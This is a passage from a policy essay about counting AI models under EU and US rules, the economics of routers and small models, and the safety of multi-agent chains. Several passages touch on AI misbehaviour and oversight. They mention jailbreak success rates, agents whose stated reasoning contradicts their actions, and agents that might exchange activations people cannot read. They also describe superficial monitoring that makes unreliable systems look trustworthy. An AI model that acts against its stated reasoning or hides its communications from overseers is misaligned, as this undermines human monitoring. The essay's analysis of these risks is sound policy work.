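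*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives a more commercial explanation. In four months, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent, but it had hurt daily user numbers because people preferred quick answers to better ones. The router must also have been expensive. If a reasoned answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, increasing the share of reasoned answers from 1 to 7 percent raises the average cost per answer by about half.

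Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI began using one model for both quick and reasoned answers on its Plus and Pro plans, with a slider to set how long it thinks. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more thinking should no longer feel like switching to a model with a different tone. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning on these plans on 14 September, except for safety purposes.

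OpenAI had therefore carried out much of its 2025 plan, but it still sells models of several sizes. In October 2026, free users got GPT-6 Luna, paying users got GPT-6 Sol, and the Pro reasoning option used the larger GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT also still combines models for some uses. Its voice model can call on a stronger one for hard questions, and GPT-6 Pro can run several agents on parts of a task at once. But in ordinary text chats, the user's subscription and choices now determine most of what the router determined in 2025.

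### Counting GPT-5 under each kind of rule

| Unit | GPT-5 in ChatGPT at launch | How far the rules settle the number |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One to five (four language models and the router) | Largely open |
| Systems | One | Mostly settled |
| Uses | No fixed number | Depends on the purposes OpenAI gives and what customers do |
| Developers | One | Settled |

The number of developers is the easiest fact to establish, since OpenAI built all of GPT-5's parts. The EU still needs a specific legal entity to hold responsible, and OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its newer models.

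ChatGPT is also fairly clearly one system, because the user reaches every model through the same interface. An outside company that builds a product on gpt-5-thinking creates another system. The router doesn't affect either conclusion. It also doesn't change the number of uses, because asking about a rash is the same use whichever model answers.

A rule about capabilities might cover only part of the product, as OpenAI's safety framework does. As a precaution, the company treated gpt-5-thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and therefore applied extra safeguards to it.

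The number of models is much harder to determine. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as "one unified system", and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI's presentation deliberately obscures what "model" means. The presentation is confusing, but there is little evidence that OpenAI intended it to be, since the company listed the parts by name on launch day.

Developers could use gpt-5-thinking without the router, so it counts as a separate model under Sun and colleagues' test. The router is probably a model too, but not a general-purpose one, because it only chooses which model to use. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he could not confirm it. Even if he was right, each model could still have answered a query alone.

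The EU might answer differently, because the European Commission counts a provider's later work on a model as part of that model. If OpenAI made the fast and reasoning models from the same initial training run, they could be one model in the EU and two under Sun and colleagues' test. The system card's account of training does not mention whether it did. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines give indicative criteria for deciding when a modification creates a new model, but no exhaustive method.

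California's and New York's laws would probably count the models behind the router separately, because they have no express rule for adding up separate training runs.

The answer also affects what a safety test measures. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 0.5 percent of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6 percent. The product's overall rate would be 6.2 percent if the router sent 7 percent of such requests to gpt-5-thinking, and about 3.6 percent if it sent half. OpenAI could therefore change the product's safety considerably by adjusting the router, without changing either model's test results.

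### How developers count their own models

Since the law does not specify how to count models, developers have been deciding for themselves in the training summaries that the EU requires for each general-purpose model. In ChatGPT, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in three forms (Instant, Thinking and Pro). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names only GPT-5.5 and covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so OpenAI seems to count the three forms as one model.

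OpenAI treats at least some of its smaller models separately. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list of such summaries kept by researchers in Dublin, has entries for GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers could not find summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI may regard these as later releases of a model it has already documented, or it may simply not have published the summaries.

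Other developers group their models differently. Mistral has separate summaries for the three sizes of its Ministral 3 model, while Nvidia has one for its whole Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one. A developer that wants less paperwork can therefore try grouping its models under one summary before it considers merging them, though the Commission may not accept every such grouping.

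### Price and delay

The strongest commercial reason to offer several models is the difference in price. Zapier, a company that connects software products, lists OpenAI's late-2026 prices for outside developers. The last column below shows what a million requests would cost at those prices, with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per request.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of a million requests |
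|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $350 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $3,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $7,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $28,000 |

A developer that sent 7 percent of these requests to Astra and the rest to Luna would pay about $2,290, which is 92 percent less than using Astra for everything. If a law made it spend an extra $1 million on documenting and testing a second model, the savings would cover this after about 39 million requests. ChatGPT has a billion users a week, so even if each made only one request a week, it would pass that number within a day. These prices include OpenAI's profit, so OpenAI's own savings would be smaller. For a product of this size, the cost of compliance is unlikely to determine how many models it contains.

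The prices also help explain why OpenAI could merge its fast and reasoning models but kept several sizes. One model can give both cheap and expensive answers by reasoning for different lengths of time. Using 5,000 extra reasoning tokens on one of these requests would raise Sol's cost from 0.7 cents to 5.7 cents. But even with no extra reasoning, Sol costs twenty times as much as Luna. A slider that controls reasoning can therefore replace a separate reasoning model more easily than it can replace a small model.

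OpenAI now leaves much of this choice to its customers. *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (OpenAI, 2026) advises developers to manage time and cost by matching the model to the workload.

### Small specialised models

Nvidia researchers Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) made a broader case for modular designs in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They argue that an agent does not need a large general model for the narrow, repetitive steps that take up much of its time, such as filling in a form or choosing a tool. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

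"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" proposes that developers record an agent's requests to its large model, remove sensitive data and group similar requests together. The developers then fine-tune a small model for each group and keep the large one for everything else. The paper estimates that small models could take over 40 to 70 percent of the requests in three open-source agents. These figures are judgements, and the researchers did not rebuild the agents to check them.

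The paper also discusses the main objections. Large models understand language more broadly, which may help even with narrow tasks. A central provider can also keep its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company that runs its own small model may leave a chip idle for most of the day. If a small model is 20 times cheaper to run at full load but the company uses only 5 percent of its capacity, each request costs as much as on a fully used large model. Someone also has to retrain the small models when the task changes.

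Nvidia sells chips for models of every size, so it has no obvious commercial interest in the argument. The argument does not rely on the law.

### Compound AI systems and the return of the single model

The case for combining parts is older than GPT-5. In *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024), Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues argued that developers were increasingly getting their best results from systems with several interacting parts. In one of their examples, a model solves 30 percent of the problems in a programming contest. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35 percent, while a system that uses the same model to generate many solutions and then tests them might reach 80 percent. They also noted that a system can look up information newer than the model's training data, and that its developer can check or filter the model's output.

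Much of this still holds, as the parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro show. But reasoning models can now do some things that developers used to write code around the model to do, such as trying a second approach when the first fails. A developer that wrote elaborate scaffolding for this in 2024 may find that a newer model does better without it.

A stronger general model can save time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations of computer tasks, the new model scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. A weaker model may need more steps, or fail and have to start again, so a customer who compares prices per token can misjudge which model is cheaper for a whole task.

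Merging models also makes a product easier to maintain. If a product has a router and four models, its maker has to retest the router whenever one of the models changes, because the best choice for a given question may have changed too. A single model also gives users a consistent tone, which was OpenAI's stated reason for the merger in August 2026. Easier maintenance and a consistent tone would be benefits of merging even without any AI law.

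### Looking for the law's influence

Nobody seems to have documented a case of an AI laboratory merging or splitting models for legal reasons, whether in a company statement, a securities filing or a survey of developers. Laboratories may have made such decisions without disclosing them. Warnings about regulation in securities filings are usually too general to show why a product has two models instead of one.

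OpenAI's release dates offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than a week after the cut-off for the two extra years that the EU gave existing models to comply. The product may not have been ready sooner, but OpenAI evidently did not think the extra two years were worth an earlier launch.

OpenAI could also have tried to gain the extra time by presenting its new models as updates of old ones, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model.

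The law's effect on OpenAI's paperwork is easier to see. Open Future, a digital policy group, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that GPT-5 still had no meaningful training summary four months after its launch. It suggested that developers might be buying time until enforcement began in August 2026. GPT-5.2 reached the EU market on 11 December 2025, but the first version of its summary is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before OpenAI introduced that model. The start of enforcement is the most likely reason for this change.

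The same reasoning would be misleading for the merger of the fast and reasoning models, even though the timing of OpenAI's announcement, on 6 August 2026, four days after enforcement began, looks suspicious. OpenAI had planned such a merger for a year and had a good commercial reason for it. It also already seemed to count the different forms of GPT-5.5 as one model, so merging them would hardly have reduced its duties.

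### Products withheld from the EU

Companies have been more open about withholding products. In June 2024, Apple postponed Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It introduced them there the following spring. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. It still offered text-only models there.

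OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, are a less clear case. When OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026, it excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and gave no reason in its release notes. The AI Act alone does not explain this well, because Switzerland and the UK are outside the EU and the exclusion mentioned only the Pro plan. OpenAI may have been concerned about privacy law, or it may have wanted to start with fewer countries, as it often does. For example, its Computer History feature reached the same three markets in August 2026, after launching elsewhere.

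Withholding a product changes who can use it but not its design. American customers still get the same models, connected in the same way and with the same risks. The company can also reverse the decision quickly once the law becomes clearer. A redesign takes engineering work, and it may affect every market because a separate European version is expensive to maintain.

A company that withholds a product because of a law expects compliance, or uncertainty about it, to cost more than the delay, while a company that redesigns the product has found a version it would rather sell under the new rules. If OpenAI had offered Europeans a dot that ran on a smaller model, or one without its own cloud computer, that could have counted as a redesign. Meta came closer by offering Europeans only the text-only models in its family, but it sold those models elsewhere too and did not have to split anything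 to offer them.

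## Whether one large model or a chain of parts is safer

Companies combine and separate models mainly for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and the cheaper design is not necessarily safer. Safety depends on whether anyone can test the parts, whether people can read what the parts send each other, how errors spread, and who is accountable for them. A chain of parts has some advantages on these points, but it loses many of them when the parts run on the same model or similar ones.

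### Drexler's bounded services

The best-known safety argument for modular AI predates ChatGPT. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to picturing very advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. He instead expected "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a task. By the definition in Sotala (2020), a service delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need to know a lot about engineering and history.

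Drexler's collection of services becomes general because it can produce new services. In slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he equated automated service development with general intelligence. If a hospital bought a new kind of scanner, one service might design a tool to read its images, another might train the tool and a third might test it. None would need to keep running afterwards or have plans for the hospital. People could still build agents, which would be one kind of product among many.

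One objection is that customers want agents. A business owner would rather tell one system to run the sales department than manage forty services, and developers now sell agents for long, loosely defined tasks. Another objection is that a group of services can act as an agent. A planning service that keeps calling other services until it reaches a sales target behaves much like the single mind that Drexler wanted to avoid.

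One general language model can now both translate and write code, though in 2019 it was reasonable to expect separate systems for these jobs. A company can still meet the definition of a service by giving the model a single task, a time limit and a fresh start each time, but all the services built on that model share its faults.

### Testing the parts and testing the product

A narrow part is easier to test because its maker can specify a correct result, such as detecting a stroke when there is one. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers developed many of their tools for task-specific AI, and that these tools rely on assumptions from when they were developed. An auditor can compare a CV scorer's results for men and women, but the auditor of a general assistant first has to guess what people will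 ask it to do.

Testing parts separately does not test how they interact, so parts that testers have judged safe on their own can be harmful together. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, and an agent may call them in many orders.

Connections also fail for ordinary reasons. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a program that recruits a team of AI agents to solve a problem. When AgentVerse ran on a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, 57 percent of its failures on a set of mathematics problems occurred because the model did not write its output in the format the program required, so the team never produced an answer. This was an unusually bad case, and newer models probably follow formats better, but a test of the model's mathematics alone would not have revealed the problem.

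Testing the whole product can also take fewer tests. As a rule of thumb, if a product passes n tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Suppose a rule allows each of ten parts to fail at most 0.1 percent of the time. The tester needs about 3,000 faultless tests for each part, or 30,000 in total. The tester needs only 300 faultless tests to show that the whole product fails at most 1 percent of the time, which is roughly the same standard. But a failed test of the whole product doesn't show which part to repair, and the developer has to repeat the tests whenever any part changes.

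### Ten steps at 99 percent

Suppose the travel agent from the earlier example needs ten steps to book a trip, and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. If failures are independent, the booking succeeds 90.4 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). For 99 percent of trips to succeed, each step would have to succeed 99.9 percent of the time. A task with a hundred steps would succeed only 37 percent of the time if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time.

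A single model that books a trip in ten steps has as many chances to make a mistake as a chain of parts that splits those steps, so the number of steps is not in itself an argument against modular designs. Splitting the work helps if specialised parts are more reliable at their own steps, and it hurts if handing work from one part to the next adds steps that can fail.

The calculation changes if one model performs all ten steps, because the failures are then unlikely to be independent. Suppose the model fails only on the 1 percent of trips with dates in the American order, and fails at every step of those trips. Each step still succeeds 99 percent of the time, and so does the whole booking. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a simple chain more reliable than the formula predicts.

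They do harm when one part is supposed to check another. Suppose the company adds a checker that catches 90 percent of the errors at each step, and the agent corrects every error it catches. The failure rate per step falls to 0.1 percent, and 99 percent of trips succeed. If the checker runs on the same model as the agent, it may misread the same dates and catch only half of the errors. Only 95.1 percent of trips then succeed, assuming errors at different steps are still independent. The company may not notice the difference if it tested the checker on another model's mistakes.

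### Different models with the same mistakes

Using a checker from another developer may help less than one would expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

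A company that compares two models' answers and investigates only disagreements would miss about 60 percent of the cases in the first set where both were wrong. Using models from different developers helps only a little. With other measured features held constant, two models from the same company matched 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 points more often in the second. Accurate models' mistakes were also more alike than those of weak models, even when the accurate models came from different companies and had different architectures.

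Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the method counts them as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task without multiple-choice keys.

They used the CV ratings to simulate a labour market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of this agreement between models is correct, since 20 perfect models would all rank weak applicants low. But if one model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may repeat the mistake.

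### Experiments with teams of agents

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of agents working in seven software frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of results. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri's team concluded that better models would not remove all of these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, which used expert annotators and 150 tasks and found that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problem either.

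*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories and reports how common each failure was. Needlessly repeated steps accounted for 15.7 percent, actions that contradicted an agent's stated reasoning for 13.2 percent, and missing or mistaken checks for 17.3 percent. A single agent can also repeat itself or skip a check, so finding these failures in teams does not show that teams are worse than single agents.

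*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from a controlled comparison. It covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement of agents and test, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six tests included financial analysis, software repair, web research and planning in the game Minecraft. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total computing budget.

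| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error factor in the working records | Reasoning turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Agents work alone, and a program joins their results | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| A lead agent directs and checks the others | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| A lead agent, plus direct contact between the others | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

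The error factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' working records, of the extra work that errors cause. It does not mean that such teams fail seventeen times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why it cannot be a ratio of failure rates. If a team fails whenever one of its n members makes an error, it is at most n times as likely to fail as one member, and the teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents. In finished tasks, teams without any checking failed 63 percent of the time and single agents 53 percent, a ratio of about 1.2.

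Results also varied widely between tasks. Teams with a lead agent solved 63 percent of the financial tasks and a single agent solved 35 percent, because several agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depended on the one before, a single agent succeeded 57 percent of the time and a team of isolated agents 17 percent. Teams seldom helped once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models probably pass that mark on many more tasks. The equal budgets also put teams at a disadvantage compared with those in real products, which often run several agents so that they can spend more.

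Later work helps explain how errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses equations like those for an epidemic. An error initially grows if

b × ρ > d

where b is the rate at which an agent passes an error to each agent it is connected to, d is the rate at which agents get rid of errors, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections). For five agents that all talk to each other, ρ is 4. For four agents that talk only to a fifth one in the middle, it is 2. With b = 0.1 and d = 0.3, errors would grow in the first team and die out in the second.

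The real teams did not follow this ranking, because b and d also depend on the arrangement. Errors saturated quickly in teams built around a central agent and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, by contrast, lead agents kept errors down, probably because they had to cross-check the results they received. A central agent that only repeats what it receives can pass a mistake to the whole team in one round.

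*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among agents that estimated probabilities. In one chain, the later agents gave a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another team, the agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared, which suggests that debate between agents is not a reliable check.

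All these experiments measured whether agents completed their tasks, which is only part of safety. Failures also differ in how much damage they do. For example, a team of agents that mistakenly books forty flights does more damage than one that fails to book any.

### Reading the messages

Agents in a chain usually send each other text, which a company can inspect. The travel agent's payment part could accept only an amount, a currency and the name of an airline, and the company could log every request and block any above €2,000. If one model plans the trip and decides on the payment in a single pass, that information moves through the model's internal calculations, which people cannot read directly.

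Such a narrow connection also loses information. The planning part may have data showing that the traveller can cancel the ticket for free until Friday, but the payment form has no field for that. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the general problem a coordination tax, because agents must compress their information into messages. A company can reduce this loss by letting the parts exchange free text, but it then has much more to read. A team with a lead agent took almost four times as many turns as a single agent.

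Agents may also stop exchanging readable messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues mention that future agents might share internal activations directly because text is slow and expensive. Such a product would still consist of several parts, but people could no longer follow the exchanges. Even a readable message may not explain what an agent did, since agents' stated reasoning sometimes contradicts their actions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies the ways messages between agents go wrong, warns that companies could use superficial monitoring to make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

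### Finding the part that failed

When several companies supply the parts, someone has to find out which part caused an accident. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews methods for this, most of which rely on records of what each agent did. With counterfactual replay, an investigator changes one step in a recorded run and lets the agents continue from there. If the result is now correct, the original step was a cause of the failure.

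Suppose the travel agent books a hotel for 3 May instead of 5 March. The part that read the email misunderstood the date, and the booking part accepted it although the return flight was on 7 March. Correcting either step would have prevented the mistake. The replay therefore shows two causes, perhaps in parts from two suppliers, and responsibility has to be divided by contract or in court. If one company had trained and sold a single model for the whole task, the customer would know whom to blame, but the company might never find out what went wrong inside the model.

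### A safety minimum for the developer or the specialist

A rule that makes one company responsible can also change how much another company does. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *PNAS*, 2026) studies this with a mathematical game in which a general-purpose developer builds a model and a specialist adapts it for a particular market. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article about the research, one of the three researchers gives the example of a medical software firm that uses a large developer's model to summarise doctors' notes.

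Each company chooses how much to invest in performance (α) and safety (β). The developer goes first and brings the product to α₀ and β₀. The specialist can then raise these to α₁ and β₁, but cannot lower them. Customers pay for the finished product, and the developer receives a share δ of the revenue. In the simplest version, with costs that rise with the square of the investment, the payoffs are:

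developer: δ(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally (δ = 0.5), the specialist earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. It stops at 0.25, where another small addition would cost as much as it earned. The developer expects this and also invests 0.25, so without any rule the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Performance works the same way and stays at 0.5 in all the cases below.

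Now suppose a regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.4 and holds only the specialist responsible. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule makes it less safe because the developer can now invest nothing in safety, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4. The developer saves 0.25² = 0.0625 in costs. The product is 0.1 less safe and earns 0.1 less, but the developer bears only half of that loss, or 0.05, so the developer gains 0.0125 overall.

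| Minimum required | Developer's safety investment | Specialist's addition | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 |
| 0.30, specialist only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 |
| 0.40, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| 0.60, specialist only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| 0.40, developer only | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.3525 | 0.4500 |
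| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

In this example, a minimum θ for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved in costs. Above 0.5, the product must be safer than it was without the rule, even though the specialist does all the safety work. At 0.75 the specialist's profit falls to zero, and under a stricter rule the developer would have to contribute more to keep the specialist in the market.

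The last row shows why companies might want regulation. Both companies earn more than they do without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. A promise alone could not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by breaking it once the developer had invested. A minimum for both companies makes the promise credible.

The general result does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum slightly below the unregulated safety level will backfire if costs are quadratic, the companies share the revenue (0 < δ < 1), and each would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. Each company does so if

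c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β)

Here c_αα and c_ββ are the cost coefficients for performance and safety, r_α and r_β are the revenues from a unit of each, and c_αβ measures how much investing in one raises the cost of the other. In the example, c_αβ is 0 and the right-hand side is 1, so the condition holds. If the market gave companies no reason to invest in safety, safety would already be zero, so a minimum could not make matters worse.

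### How far the result carries over

The game's most doubtful assumption is that safety is a single quantity that either company can supply, so the specialist can make up for everything the developer left out. A medical software firm can add human review and test its summaries, but it may not be able to find a weakness hidden in the developer's model, as Fast Company Middle East acknowledges. If the required tests could detect such weaknesses and only the developer could fix them, the developer would have to do so or lose its share of the revenue. If the tests missed them, the product might pass and still be less safe than the game predicts.

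The game also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum, and that the developer can predict the specialist's response. It includes only one developer. If there were several, a specialist could choose one that had invested more, and Laufer and colleagues think such competition might reduce the problem. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the two companies bargained over the revenue share. Weak rules could still backfire in these games, but only within a narrow range and with modest effects, and rules that benefited both companies were more common.

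There is little evidence from AI companies so far. Laufer and colleagues instead compare the game with Amazon's use of delivery contractors, in which Amazon has denied liability for crashes and said the contractor was responsible. They present their result as a possibility, not as a measurement of any existing law's effects.

It is still relevant to the EU, where a hospital product built on an ordinary general-purpose model must meet safety requirements, while the model's provider mainly has to supply documents. This resembles a safety minimum for the specialist alone. It would backfire only if the requirements were below what the two companies would have achieved anyway, and nobody has measured whether they are. Models with systemic risk come closer to the last row of the table, since their providers have safety duties too.

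### Rules that encourage tests of the whole

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI assess linked parts by their joint effect on a decision, which gives a vendor a strong reason to test its whole product. A hiring firm gains little from showing that its parser, scorer and agent each work if the three together reject good applicants. Medical device rules give a vendor less reason to test the whole product, because they cover the medical module and its connections but not unrelated failures in the other modules.

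Rules about models mostly encourage tests of one part of a system. The perplexity proposal is the clearest case, since adding tools or other models does not change a model's perplexity score. The EU's Code of Practice requires more, since providers must test models that pose systemic risk together with realistic tools. New York City's hiring law requires an audit of the software's results, but not of the final choices employers make with them.

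But testing the finished product is not enough by itself. In the game, the minimum standard that backfires applies to the finished product, and only the specialist is responsible for meeting it. A regulator could avoid this by also requiring the developer to test its model, and by setting the standard for the finished product above the level companies already reach.
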